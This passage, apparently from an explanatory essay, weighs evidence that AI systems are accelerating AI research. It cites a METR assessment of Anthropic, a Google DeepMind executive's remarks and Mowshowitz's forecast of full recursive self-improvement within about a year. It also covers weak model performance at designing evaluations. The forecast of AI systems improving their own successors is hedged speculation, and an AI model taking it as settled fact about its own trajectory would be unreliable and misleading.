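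METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. Outsiders can't easily check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

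The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. In this process, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His remark is weaker evidence than METR's estimate, because it is not a measurement and comes from the head of a company that sells AI.

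If METR is right about Anthropic, the closest human precedent is Kremer's feedback loop, with AI systems as additional inventors. The first of Pope's two routes to rapid progress would already be partly open. Pope could still be right about evolution, because he treated AI research by AI as a separate cause.

How far the loop can go depends on what limits it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

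The analogy might hold for judgment. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have trouble training a model to choose a research direction because a mistake may not show for a long time, as with preparing manioc.
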